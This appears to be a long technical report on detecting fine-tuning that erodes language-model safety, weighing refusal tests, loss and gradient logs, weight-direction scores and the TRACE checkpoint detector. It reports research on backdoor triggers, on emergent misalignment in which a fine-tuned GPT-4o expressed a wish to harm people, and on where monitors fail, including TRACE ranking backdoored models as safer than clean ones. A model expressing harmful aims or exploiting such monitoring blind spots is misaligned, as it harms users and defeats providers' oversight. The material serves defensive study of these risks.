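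The models' answers also became less safe, but at a different pace. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, where a higher average means safer answers. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, p rose quickly from 0 to about 6 while the safety score slipped from about 5.0 to 4.0. Then p rose more slowly, and the score collapsed to below 1.0. For four of the six combinations, they also list the five checkpoints after which safety fell most for a given amount of movement. All of these were between steps 3,150 and 6,150, when the model had already been through the data five times. This measure can exaggerate late changes somewhat, because it divides by the movement, which was slowing down, but it still fits a collapse in the second half of the run.

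On this evidence, a provider that tracked p would have seen a large change in the weights well before the worst of the damage. But p may also rise when nothing is wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made the danger direction by training a model to imitate example answers, which is also what an ordinary fine-tuning job does. Some of the overlap may come from learning to imitate answers of any kind. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared weight changes after 25 steps, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. Compared with a job on harmful data, a job on ordinary Alpaca examples scored 0.11 and one on their reworded examples scored 0.14. That difference is small, given that the Alpaca data did very little damage in their experiments and the reworded examples did a lot.

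There is more direct evidence that the danger direction is related to safety. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues moved the original weights along it, without any further training, all three models became less safe, and a larger move reduced safety further.

They then used the two directions to score individual training examples. For each example, they calculated the update it would produce on its own, scaled it to the same magnitude as the others, and subtracted its overlap with the safety direction from its overlap with the danger direction. Without the scaling, short answers get high scores whether or not they do much damage. After training on 1,000 of the highest-scoring Dolly examples, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71.3 per cent of test requests, according to Llama Guard, compared with 2.6 per cent after training on 1,000 of the lowest-scoring ones. These runs used a higher learning rate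 than the runs that tracked the weights, and the figures are for the finished models, so it is unknown when refusals began to fail.

Results like these help explain why one study finds ordinary data harmless and another does not, since a random 1,000 examples may contain many risky ones or few. The scores are probably less reliable than they look, because each depends on the set of weights used to calculate it, and the researchers sometimes switched to another set when their first choice did not predict the damage consistently. A provider scoring a new customer's file could not do that, because it would not yet know the damage.

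### An early rise and a recovery

Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmful answers rise early and safety later recover, which is almost the reverse of a slow decline. Most runs used batches of 16, so an epoch took about 797 steps on their Alpaca data, 532 on science questions and 468 on school mathematics. Some runs needed smaller batches to fit in memory and took two or four times as many steps. The researchers tested nothing before the end of the first epoch, so refusals could have started to fall at step 5 or step 500.

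The lasting changes in safety were mostly small. Qwen-3-4B became much safer on the science and mathematics data, but for the other three models, the harmfulness rate at the most accurate checkpoint was within two percentage points of the original model's. These checkpoints usually came from the last epoch. A customer who stopped after epoch one because of a bad safety result might have ended up with a less accurate and less safe model than the finished one.

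Vishnubhotla and colleagues and Wang, Zhang and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, but the model's safety recovered in one study and steadily worsened in the other. The learning rate is a plausible reason, since it was 40 times higher in the runs that recovered. At that rate, a model may pass through its least safe period in an epoch or two, while a slower one may still be getting less safe after ten. The groups also used different judges, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of the recovery is not yet clear.

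### Answers that comply, and answers that make no sense

Some of these studies count refusals and others count harmful answers, and a model can stop refusing without becoming harmful. For example, a model asked how to get back at a noisy neighbour might suggest complaining to the council. That answer would count as compliance in the first kind of study but not as harmful in the second.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both kinds of judge on models trained on Alpaca. Llama Guard labels an answer safe or unsafe. The judge that came with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, labels whether an answer directly helps with the request. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harmful answers became rarer between the first and fifth epochs, while compliance rose overall. A provider that tracked harmfulness would have let the job continue, but tracking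 refusals might have led it to halt the job.

The same gap appears in Wang, Hu and colleagues' figures for their reworded examples. At step 1,000, 94 per cent of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers had no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was 2.47 out of 5. When they added 2,000 chat summaries to the training data, that share rose to 96 per cent and the harm score fell to 1.90. The phrase rule shows that the model had stopped refusing, but it overstates how much the answers would help an attacker.

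Incoherent answers, such as the single letters that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, distort these scores further. Another of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, trained on true-or-false questions, replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe too. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-8B had a harmfulness rate of 35.8 per cent, up from 6.8 per cent, but many of the answers counted as harmful were probably meaningless.

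The effect of a "FALSE" reply on a refusal score depends on the judge. The phrase rule would count it as an answered request because it contains no refusal phrase, and the ASR would go up. The SORRY-Bench judge is instructed to count any reply that doesn't help with the request as non-compliance. If the judge followed that instruction, a model that could no longer write a sentence would appear to refuse nearly everything.

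To catch this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, in their case the much older GPT-2, predicts a text, and incoherent text tends to score high. Measuring perplexity would not catch every broken model. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 copies of the same fluent refusal. Its ASR was zero, but it also refused all 200 ordinary requests in a separate test. A provider would notice this immediately if each checkpoint test included some harmless questions.

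### Whether a test at the end of each epoch would be in time

The table puts the main runs on a common scale. "Examples seen" counts an example again each time the model trains on it.

| Training data | Steps per epoch | Earliest result | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples (Asif and Amiri) | 1 to 10 | Step 100 (100 to 1,000 examples seen) | ASR up from 7% to 11% |
| 1,000 ordinary examples (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | 250 | Step 300 (1,200 seen) | Almost no harmful answers |
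| 1,000 reworded examples (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | 250 | Step 300 (1,200 seen) | ASR up from 1% to 94% |
| 5,000 ordinary examples (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | 625 | Step 150 (1,200 seen) | Start of a decline that was steepest after step 3,150 (25,200 seen) |
| 7,473 to 12,750 ordinary examples (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | About 468 to 797 | End of epoch one | Harmful answers generally more common |

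Asif and Amiri's batch size is unknown, but ten examples can't fill more than ten steps per epoch. A provider testing after every epoch would have run at least nine tests before step 100, when the ASR had risen by only four points, so it would have caught the problem in time. But a normal job of this size is much shorter. Three epochs would take at most 30 steps, and it isn't known how this model's refusals change that early. Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 model lost half its refusals in five steps.

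Epoch-end testing fails most clearly on the reworded examples. The first test would have come at step 250, only 50 steps before the 8-billion-parameter model was answering 94 per cent of harmful requests. It would probably have caught the problem, but the only safe version left would have been the original model. Catching the problem earlier would have required tests during the first epoch, though the published figures don't show how early they would have been needed.

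Testing at the end of each epoch would have been frequent enough to catch the slow decline. A provider could have run five tests before the steepest part and halted the job with a usable checkpoint. If it had kept checkpoints from the last three epochs, as OpenAI does, and tested only the finished model, all three checkpoints would have come from the period of collapse.

File size matters too, because a larger file makes an epoch longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Alpaca examples. At their batch size, one epoch of that job takes 6,250 steps, as many as the entire ten-epoch job on 5,000 Dolly examples in which the same model's safety score collapsed. If safety declined at a similar rate per step, the first epoch-end test of the larger job would come after the score had already collapsed. Microsoft's automatic batch size keeps most epochs to about 500 steps.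 A test at that point would be soon enough for a slow decline of this kind, but it would come 200 steps after the reworded examples had removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

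## What loss and gradient curves show about safety

The training loss and the size of the gradient take the least extra computation to monitor, because a fine-tuning job already calculates both at every step, but neither measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. When every training example is harmful, the model's behaviour gets worse as the loss falls. On ordinary data, though, runs with similar task scores have ended with very different rates of harmful answers. Evidence also conflicts on whether the gradient spikes when a model turns broadly harmful. A provider would probably learn more by calculating a second loss on refusals that are not in the customer's file.

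### Why refusals can disappear while the loss falls

The bicycle shop's training loss depends only on how well the model predicts the replies in the shop's file. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning data like this contains no harmful content and no examples of refusals.

Training loss can be the same for two versions of a model that refuse harmful requests at very different rates. Suppose two versions of the shop's model both give each word of the example replies a probability of 0.9, so both have a training loss of 0.11 per word. When asked for malware, the first version might start its answer with a refusal 95 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent of the time.

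A provider could distinguish them with a second loss, on a fixed list of harmful requests hⱼ and suitable refusals rⱼ:

R(θ) = − Σ log p(rⱼ | hⱼ; θ)

Here θ is the current set of weights. If only the first word of the refusal is uncertain, it adds 0.05 to R for the first version and 3.0 for the second.

One training step affects the two losses differently. Let g be the gradient of L, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and let q be the gradient of R. In the simplest form of training, with a small learning rate η, the weights change by −ηg, and so

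change in L ≈ −η‖g‖²

change in R ≈ −η⟨g, q⟩

The first quantity is never positive, so L falls. The second can have either sign, so the step makes refusals more likely if g and q point in broadly the same direction and less likely if they point in opposite directions. A training log usually contains L and sometimes ‖g‖, but not q.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called A-GEM that does use this inner product. A-GEM constrains each update and aims to keep it from raising the loss on a set of safety examples. After training on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.6 per cent of harmful requests with A-GEM and 16.0 per cent without it, by the phrase rule. A-GEM also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of instruction-following marked out of 10, from 4.46 to 3.81.

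### Experiments that plotted a second loss

*Lisa* (2024), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, plots the loss on safety training data against the number of fine-tuning steps, which gives a curve much like R. Under ordinary fine-tuning, this loss rose significantly. The paper concludes that the model had completely lost what it learned in safety training, but the curve alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model that has learned the bicycle shop's chatty style might still refuse, but in words that the fixed refusals don't contain. R would rise, and a provider that halted the job would be acting on a false alarm.

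A provider can partly guard against this by also plotting the loss on harmful answers. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this for two fine-tuning jobs on Llama-2-7B. The first job used only harmful examples. The model's loss fell sharply on those examples and also fell on harmful examples it had never seen, and its answers became much more harmful. The second job used SST2, a collection of short texts labelled as positive or negative. The loss on harmful answers rose slightly, and the model's harmfulness hardly changed. The curve therefore distinguished the two jobs correctly, but the jobs were very different. A harder test would use data that looks harmless but weakens refusals, and no such curve seems to have been published for that kind of data.

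Wang, Hu and colleagues instead used a refusal loss to measure a training file before the job began. For each harmless training instruction, they calculated the original model's average per-token loss on the reply "I can't fulfill that request". A low value means the model is inclined to refuse. They then made four versions of the same 100 Alpaca examples, rewording the instructions to different degrees but keeping the answers unchanged, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version for 250 steps.

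| Refusal loss before training | Instructions refused before training | Harm score after training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original instructions gave a harm score of 1.00. The four jobs used the same answers, number of examples and number of steps, so checking the answers would not have revealed the difference that the refusal loss predicted. But each result comes from one run, and these instructions were deliberately unusual.

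The refusal loss, R, can also change when the model's answers don't. In the researchers' main data set, the original model gave no detectable refusal to 658 of the reworded instructions, yet in 99.7 per cent of these cases the rewording had made the fixed refusal more likely. That percentage is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the rewordings for this effect, but it shows that R could reveal a shift before any test answer changes. R could also rise or fall a little in a job where no answer ever changes.

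Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, predict what such a curve should look like early in a job on harmless data. They assume that the original model is already as good as it can be at giving safe answers. In that case q is zero at the start, and any change in R depends on how the loss curves. The argument then has two steps:

- A few directions in the space of weights matter much more for safety than the rest. If the weights move a distance d along them, R rises roughly in proportion to d².
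- A harmless job's first updates are nearly at right angles to these directions. As the weights change, the gradient turns, and it can turn towards them. The distance then grows with the square of training time, so d is proportional to t².

Together these make R rise with t⁴. If R had risen by 0.001 by step 50, it would have risen by 0.016 by step 100 and 0.625 by step 250. A provider that extended a straight line from the first 50 steps would badly underestimate the damage. If a job's updates moved along the sensitive directions from the start, as they might with harmful data, R would rise with t² and the early readings would be less misleading.

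The prediction applies only while the weights are still close to the originals, so it cannot describe the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later epochs. Springer and colleagues' experiments also tested whether the geometry predicts which data sets do the most damage, rather than testing this prediction. It is too early to base an alarm on the fourth power, but the warning about flat early readings is plausible.

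### Similar task scores with different safety

If every model that fit the customer's task well lost its refusals to the same degree, a provider could infer safety from the loss curve. In their main experiments, which bear on this question, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs to compensate.

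Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation generally made the models safer at similar MT-Bench scores. In one comparison, a lower learning rate cut the attack success rate from 15.6 to 8.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues argue that large or noisy updates push the weights out of the region where the model refuses reliably, which is much narrower than the region where it does ordinary tasks well.

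They also tried averaging the weights over training. After each step t, the method updates a running average θ̄:

θ̄ₜ = m θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m) θₜ

The table compares standard settings, the best settings found and weight averaging for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate (ASR) is scored by the phrase rule on 520 harmful requests.

| Training data | Method | MT-Bench | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Standard settings | 4.46 | 16.0% |
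| Dolly | Best settings | 4.89 | 4.6% |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.7% |
| Alpaca | Standard settings | 4.98 | 18.5% |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 4.67 | 8.1% |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.1% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | Standard settings | 3.03 | 45.8% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | Best settings | 3.03 | 0.0% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | Weight averaging | 4.62 | 0.0% |

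In the "obedient agent" rows, which are the most striking, two runs had the same task score, but one answered nearly half of the harmful requests and the other answered none. The choice of data had a similar effect. A model trained on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions, scored 5.04 with an ASR of 0.2 per cent, while the Alpaca model scored 4.98 with an ASR of 18.5 per cent.

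This is good evidence that task performance doesn't determine safety, but only indirect evidence about the loss curve. Kim and colleagues report MT-Bench scores, not training losses, and a run with a lower learning rate may have fitted Dolly less closely. The scores are also somewhat noisy, with 3.88 in one table and 4.46 in another for what appears to be the same standard Dolly run.

They also added random noise to the weights without any training. At a certain level of noise, the model's safety disappeared, while its task score declined only slowly. A provider watching performance on ordinary tasks could therefore see little wrong with a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

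Weight averaging also worked on two models of about 3 billion parameters. After training on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B had an ASR of 63.5 per cent with standard settings, 13.3 per cent with the best settings and 3.1 per cent with averaging. Averaging was a weaker defence against prompts written to trick a model into complying. The averaged Qwen model gave harmful answers to 70.6 per cent of these, slightly more than the model with the best settings.

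It isn't clear why averaging works so well. Kim and colleagues say that the average retains the original model's knowledge of safety. But under their printed formula, with m at 0.25, the original weights make up only about a thousandth of the average after five steps. That is the value of m behind the 2.7 per cent result in one of their tables. Elsewhere they give m as 0.1, which would make the original weights' share shrink even faster. Their code may work differently from the formula. The timing of updates also mattered, and the ASR was 12.1 per cent when they updated the average every five steps instead of every step.

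### Emergent misalignment and the loss

A model trained on narrow harmful data can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by training GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws, after which its answers to questions on other topics began to express a wish to harm people.

Lost refusals are a different problem from emergent misalignment. Tests for emergent misalignment use innocent questions and look for harmful answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also gave their misaligned models a standard test of harmful requests and found no strong effect. A provider that tested only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

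In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on narrow harmful data sets, such as risky financial advice. In most cases, the lower the training loss, the more harmful the model's answers to unrelated questions.

To look for an exception, they then trained Qwen2.5-32B on the financial advice with five learning-rate schedules and searched for any pair of runs in which the one with the lower loss also behaved clearly better. The differences they found were small, and got smaller as they used more test questions. Kim and colleagues did find settings that preserved safety, but their training data were mostly harmless. When all the answers in a file are harmful, it may be hard for a model to learn the file well without becoming harmful.

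Even so, a provider could not convert a loss into a safety score for a new customer, because the damage that accompanies a given amount of learning depends on what the training file contains. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. The most upvoted and most downvoted answers both caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted ones caused more.

The loss may also be useful for timing. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code for about 40 steps, and tested roughly eight checkpoints per run. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) became misaligned in both of their runs. These two models are far larger than those in most experiments on fine-tuning and safety, and perhaps closer to what commercial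 services offer.

In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last safe checkpoint, meaning the last one at which the test found no significant change. Smaller changes may have begun earlier. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached its last safe checkpoint at step 8, having learned 93 per cent of the task in one run and all of it in the other, and its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. But one Qwen3-235B run had learned only 75 per cent of the task by its last safe checkpoint, at step 12, and Llama-3.1-70B had learned 87 per cent by step 28.

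Schreiber and Goldstein cite similar evidence from Arnold and Lörch's *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), which found that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in the model's style and persona had peaked. If this order is common, a job on narrow harmful data is riskiest when the loss has nearly stopped falling.

### The gradient norm

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient:

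‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

where each gₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to one trainable weight. A large norm means that small changes in the weights would change the loss a lot. The norm measures the strength of the push on the weights and leaves out its direction, although the direction determines what happens to refusals.

A peak in the gradient norm could still be useful if it regularly occurred when a model's behaviour changed. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) described a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour, with a clear spike in the norm.

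Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tested its answers to eight innocent questions every 25 steps. The only spike within a phase came at about step 200, and they considered it spurious. Misaligned answers had jumped soon after the risky training began, so in this model the spike probably came after the change in behaviour.

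They also tracked how sharply the weights of a very small LoRA adapter changed direction. The weights turned suddenly near step 200 of the first phase but made no similar turn in the later phases, and their direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. They found no match between the turn and the misaligned answers, though the comparison is somewhat loose because the answers came from a run with a larger adapter.

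The gradient norm jumped at the two points where the training data changed, near steps 700 and 1,400. At the first, the data switched from risky to safe advice, so a monitor that halted the job at every spike would have stopped it just as the model began to improve. The norm was also lower during the safe phase. This might mean that the model resists learning harmful advice, as Rao and colleagues suggest, but the safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, which could also have affected the norm.

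*Lisa* describes a run with safety data in which the gradient norm fell at first and then rose, yet the loss on safe answers ended lower than in ordinary fine-tuning. Loss spikes can also have purely technical causes. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training an open language model from scratch, describes a severe spike at about step 464,000 and attributes loss spikes largely to aggressive learning-rate schedules and to lag in the averages that the optimizer keeps.

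### Using the logs in a real job

A provider can tell from loss and gradient logs alone when a job is failing to learn or has become unstable. It might also notice an abrupt change in the data. If the last 200 examples in the bicycle shop's file were harmful and the service trained on the file in order, both curves might jump when it reached those examples. Shuffling the file, which is common in training, would mix them with the rest and probably remove the jump.

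A provider could also end jobs once the validation loss stops improving. In several of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, this rule might have stopped training before the model became misaligned, though not in the run where the model still had a quarter of the task to learn. On ordinary data, stopping early could leave the model less safe, because safety sometimes recovers in later epochs, as it did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments.

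The logs would not reliably show when harmless data, such as Wang, Hu and colleagues' reworded instructions, weakens refusals. To detect this, the provider has to test the model on something outside the customer's file. The provider could start by calculating R on a hundred fixed requests, which takes little compute because the model only scores existing refusals and doesn't write answers. Since R can rise when only the wording of refusals has changed, a rise is a better reason to run a full refusal test than to halt the job.

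## Reading a checkpoint's weights without running it: the TRACE method

A provider can also look for signs of harmful training in a checkpoint's weights, without running the model. One such method, TRACE, compares the checkpoint with reference models trained on purely harmful or purely harmless data. In its developers' experiments, TRACE ranked models very accurately by how much harmful data they were trained on. But no one has shown that its score rises before the model's answers get worse, and it failed on models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret word.

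### From weights to a score

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, introduced TRACE for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Wang, Zhang and colleagues had measured how far a job moved the weights along a "danger direction", but their ordinary jobs moved that way too. TRACE also uses harmless reference models, so movement that all fine-tuning has in common need not count as harmful. It has five steps:

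1. Subtract the original weights θ₀ from the checkpoint's weights θₜ to get the change, Δ = θₜ − θ₀.
2. Train three groups of reference models from the same original model. One group learns to answer harmful requests, another to refuse them, and the last to handle ordinary conversation, mathematics and code.
3. Average the weight changes within each group. Call the averages C (compliance), S (refusal) and B (ordinary data), and combine the two harmless ones into N = ½(S + B).
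4. Find the numbers a and b, neither of them negative, that make ‖Δ − aC − bN‖² as small as possible.
5. Calculate the score, a / (a + b).

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the reference runs give C = (4, 1), S = (1, 4) and B = (1, 2). Then N = (1, 3). If a customer's job changes the weights by Δ = (2.1, 3.0), the best fit is a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, because 0.3 × (4, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 3) = (2.1, 3.0). The score is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. If the job moved the weights twice as far in the same direction, a and b would both double and the score would stay at 0.25.

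A change equal to S would need a negative a, so the method sets a to 0 and the score is 0. A change equal to B would score 0.125 even though that job contained no harmful data, so the score does not estimate the harmful share of the file. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.103 after training on no harmful data and 0.849 after training on only harmful data.

The fit is exact with two weights, but a real model has billions, and much of a job's change may match neither C nor N. The score doesn't measure this remainder. If the model in the example had a third weight that no reference run changed, the customer's job could change that weight by 40 and the score would still be 0.25.

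The calculation takes little compute because the fit needs only inner products between weight changes. For LoRA jobs, a program can get these from the thin matrices without multiplying them out. A refusal test, by contrast, requires the model to generate answers at every checkpoint.

### Ranking models by their harmful data

In their main experiment, Bao and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on files of 100 examples. They varied the harmful share of the file across 19 values from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten runs at each, which gave 190 checkpoints per model and 760 in all. For each model, the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means that both put the checkpoints in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

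A training file with more harmful answers also has more harmful requests, so the score might reflect the subject of the data. To rule this out, the researchers trained pairs of models with the same requests, example order, random seed and settings, changing only the answers to the harmful requests from compliance to refusal. As the share of harmful requests grew, the score rose for the models trained on compliant answers, but stayed much lower and generally fell for those trained on refusals. A data screen might reject a file because it contains refusals of harmful requests, but a model trained on those refusals would probably get a low TRACE score.

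The score also followed the share of harmful examples more closely than their number. Quadrupling the size of the file while keeping that share fixed barely changed the score.

Bao and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, to measure how well the score separates two groups of models. The curve plots the share of harmful models that an alarm flags against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the score tends to rank harmless models above harmful ones.

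| Harmful share of the file | AUROC against models trained on ordinary data | AUROC against matched models trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In a file of 100 examples, 1 per cent is a single harmful example, which the model was trained on about 16 times. Each figure comes from ten models of each kind per base model, so the high values are less exact than they look. A provider also can't work out where to set the alarm from a high AUROC alone. Changing the learning rate or the number of steps moved the scores up or down but hardly affected their order, so a threshold that works for one customer's settings might cause false alarms with another's.

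Bao and colleagues also ran a larger experiment that was closer to a commercial job. They trained Llama and Qwen for one epoch on 10,000 varied instructions, with between 0 and 10 per cent harmful examples, and reused the references from the small runs. The rank correlation between TRACE's scores and the share of harmful examples was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

When harmful examples made up 1 per cent of the training data (100 examples), the model trained to comply scored higher on TRACE than its matched partner trained to refuse, in all three pairs for each base model. The compliant models' attack success rate (ASR) was also higher, by about 38 percentage points for Llama and 12 for Qwen. Refusal training may account for some of that gap by making the partners safer. Even so, testing the models' answers would probably have caught at least the compliant Llama models, so these results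 don't show that TRACE is more sensitive than such a test.

### Whether the score rises before ASR

Bao and colleagues compared the score with ASR at 300 checkpoints. They trained each of the four models on purely harmful, refusal or ordinary data, with five runs of each kind, and saved checkpoints at steps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200. To measure ASR, they applied four automated methods of tricking a model into compliance and used a classifier to identify harmful answers. The rank correlation between the score and ASR was 0.931 for Llama, 0.887 for Qwen, 0.854 for OLMo and 0.716 for Mistral.

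These correlations combine three very different kinds of training, so a score could correlate with ASR just by distinguishing the kinds. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of data and the stage of training, the correlations fell to 0.52 for Llama, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.30 for OLMo and −0.18 for Mistral.

For monitoring, changes within a single run matter more. The score and ASR were positively correlated in 46 of the 60 runs, with a median correlation of 0.52. In the 10,000-example experiment, the researchers tested six runs with 5 per cent harmful data after each fifth of training. Both measures rose overall, but the correlation was positive in only four of the six runs, with a median of about 0.4. Five checkpoints per run are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

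All these comparisons use the score and ASR from the same checkpoint. If both rose steadily through a run, the correlation would be 1 regardless of which started rising first. To test TRACE as an early warning, researchers would have to check whether scores from checkpoints whose answers are still safe predict ASR later in the run. Bao and colleagues don't do this, so TRACE's use as an early warning is unproven.

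The early checkpoints do not settle the matter either. The harmful runs contained only harmful data, which can weaken refusals within five steps, so score differences at step 10 could come after the change in behaviour. In the 10,000-example runs, the first checkpoint did not come until step 125.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer harmful answers, in separate runs of 50 to 2,000 steps. Across these runs, the size of the weight change and the attack success rate (ASR) had a rank correlation of about 0.99. Paul leaves to future work whether the problem can be detected in the weights before it appears in the answers, which is also an open question for TRACE.

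The evidence for an early signal is somewhat more direct for hidden states, the numbers inside a model as it reads a prompt. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a method that runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, filters out differences that reflect writing style, and measures what is left. In a job with 5 per cent harmful medical advice, the method raised an alarm at the first checkpoint, although Parekh's tests of the answers detected nothing at that share.

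But those tests used only 30 prompts, and there is no evidence that the answers in that job became harmful later. The models were also small, with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. In Bao and colleagues' much larger Llama model, even 1 per cent harmful data changed the answers considerably, at least when someone was trying to trick the model.

### What a provider would need

A provider has to build new references for each base model. Four runs per group were enough for Llama and Mistral, and eight for Qwen and OLMo, so each base model needs 12 to 24 reference runs. At 100 steps with batches of 16, these runs process about as many examples as 6 to 13 jobs the size of the bicycle shop's. The provider can reuse the references for every customer of that model, but it also has to make and safely store several models that answer harmful requests.

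The references don't have to match the customer's data closely. When Bao and colleagues wrote new harmful, code and mathematics examples that shared no prompts with the reference data, the rank correlations were still at least 0.983. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the team tested nothing larger.

They tested only supervised fine-tuning, while Microsoft and OpenAI also offer reinforcement fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Paul's results suggest that a detector built for one training method may fail on another. A classifier trained to recognize harmful preference training had an AUROC of 0.00 on models whose weights Paul had edited directly, ranking every one of them as healthier than the preference-trained models. The edited models produced gibberish, however, so working models might give a different result.

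Bao and colleagues didn't test any harmless data that weakens refusals, such as Wang, Hu and colleagues' reworded instructions, so it is also unclear how TRACE would score such data. The resulting change might resemble C because the model learned to answer instead of refusing, or B because the answers were harmless.

### Comparison with rival methods

Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five alternatives. The simplest measures only the size of the weight change. The others are versions of published methods:

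- "Spectral" summarizes the shape of the weight change with a few statistics, following Paul.
- WeightWatch-SVD compares the main directions of the change, an idea from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*.
- PEFTGuard, which Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, designed to find hidden triggers, trains a neural network to classify weight changes.
- CANARY measures hidden states, so it is the only one of the five that has to run the model.

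The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the four base models.

| Method | Same kind of data as the references | Matched compliance and refusal | Different public harmful data | Newly written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Spectral | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| WeightWatch-SVD | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.435 | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
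| CANARY | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

TRACE's lowest result is on the kind of data it should handle best. This may be because the two tests on other data left out the files that are hardest to detect, those with less than 5 per cent harmful examples.

Bao and colleagues, who developed TRACE, ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt every published method they tested against it. Their version of Spectral used a single layer and left out the direction of the change, which Paul had found to be by far the most informative feature. Zhong and Raghunathan's method examines weight matrices that these jobs never trained, and it flags individual prompts instead of scoring whole checkpoints. CANARY had no official code available, so Bao and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 for CANARY with 1 per cent harmful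 data, but only 0.82 to 0.86 for jobs that use a very small LoRA adapter, so the small adapters in this comparison may explain part of its poor result. TRACE's advantage is large, but an independent comparison with the original methods could well find a smaller one.

### Harmful behaviour that needs a trigger

Qi and colleagues hid harmful behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo behind three nonsense words. Researchers call such words a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on a public data set that pairs instructions containing one nonsense word with toxic answers. To check that the attack worked, they first trained each model for 200 steps on 500 of these examples and 500 clean ones. The models gave harmful answers at least 99.7 per cent of the time with the trigger and at most 0.5 per cent without it.

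They then varied the share of trigger examples from 1 to 50 per cent and scored the resulting models. TRACE's average AUROC was 0.232, so it usually rated a model with a backdoor as less harmful than a clean one. When a quarter or half of the examples contained the trigger, it did so every time. An AUROC this low can't be fully explained by the score ignoring weight changes that no reference shares. The trigger may mainly cause such changes, but that could only explain an AUROC near 0.5.

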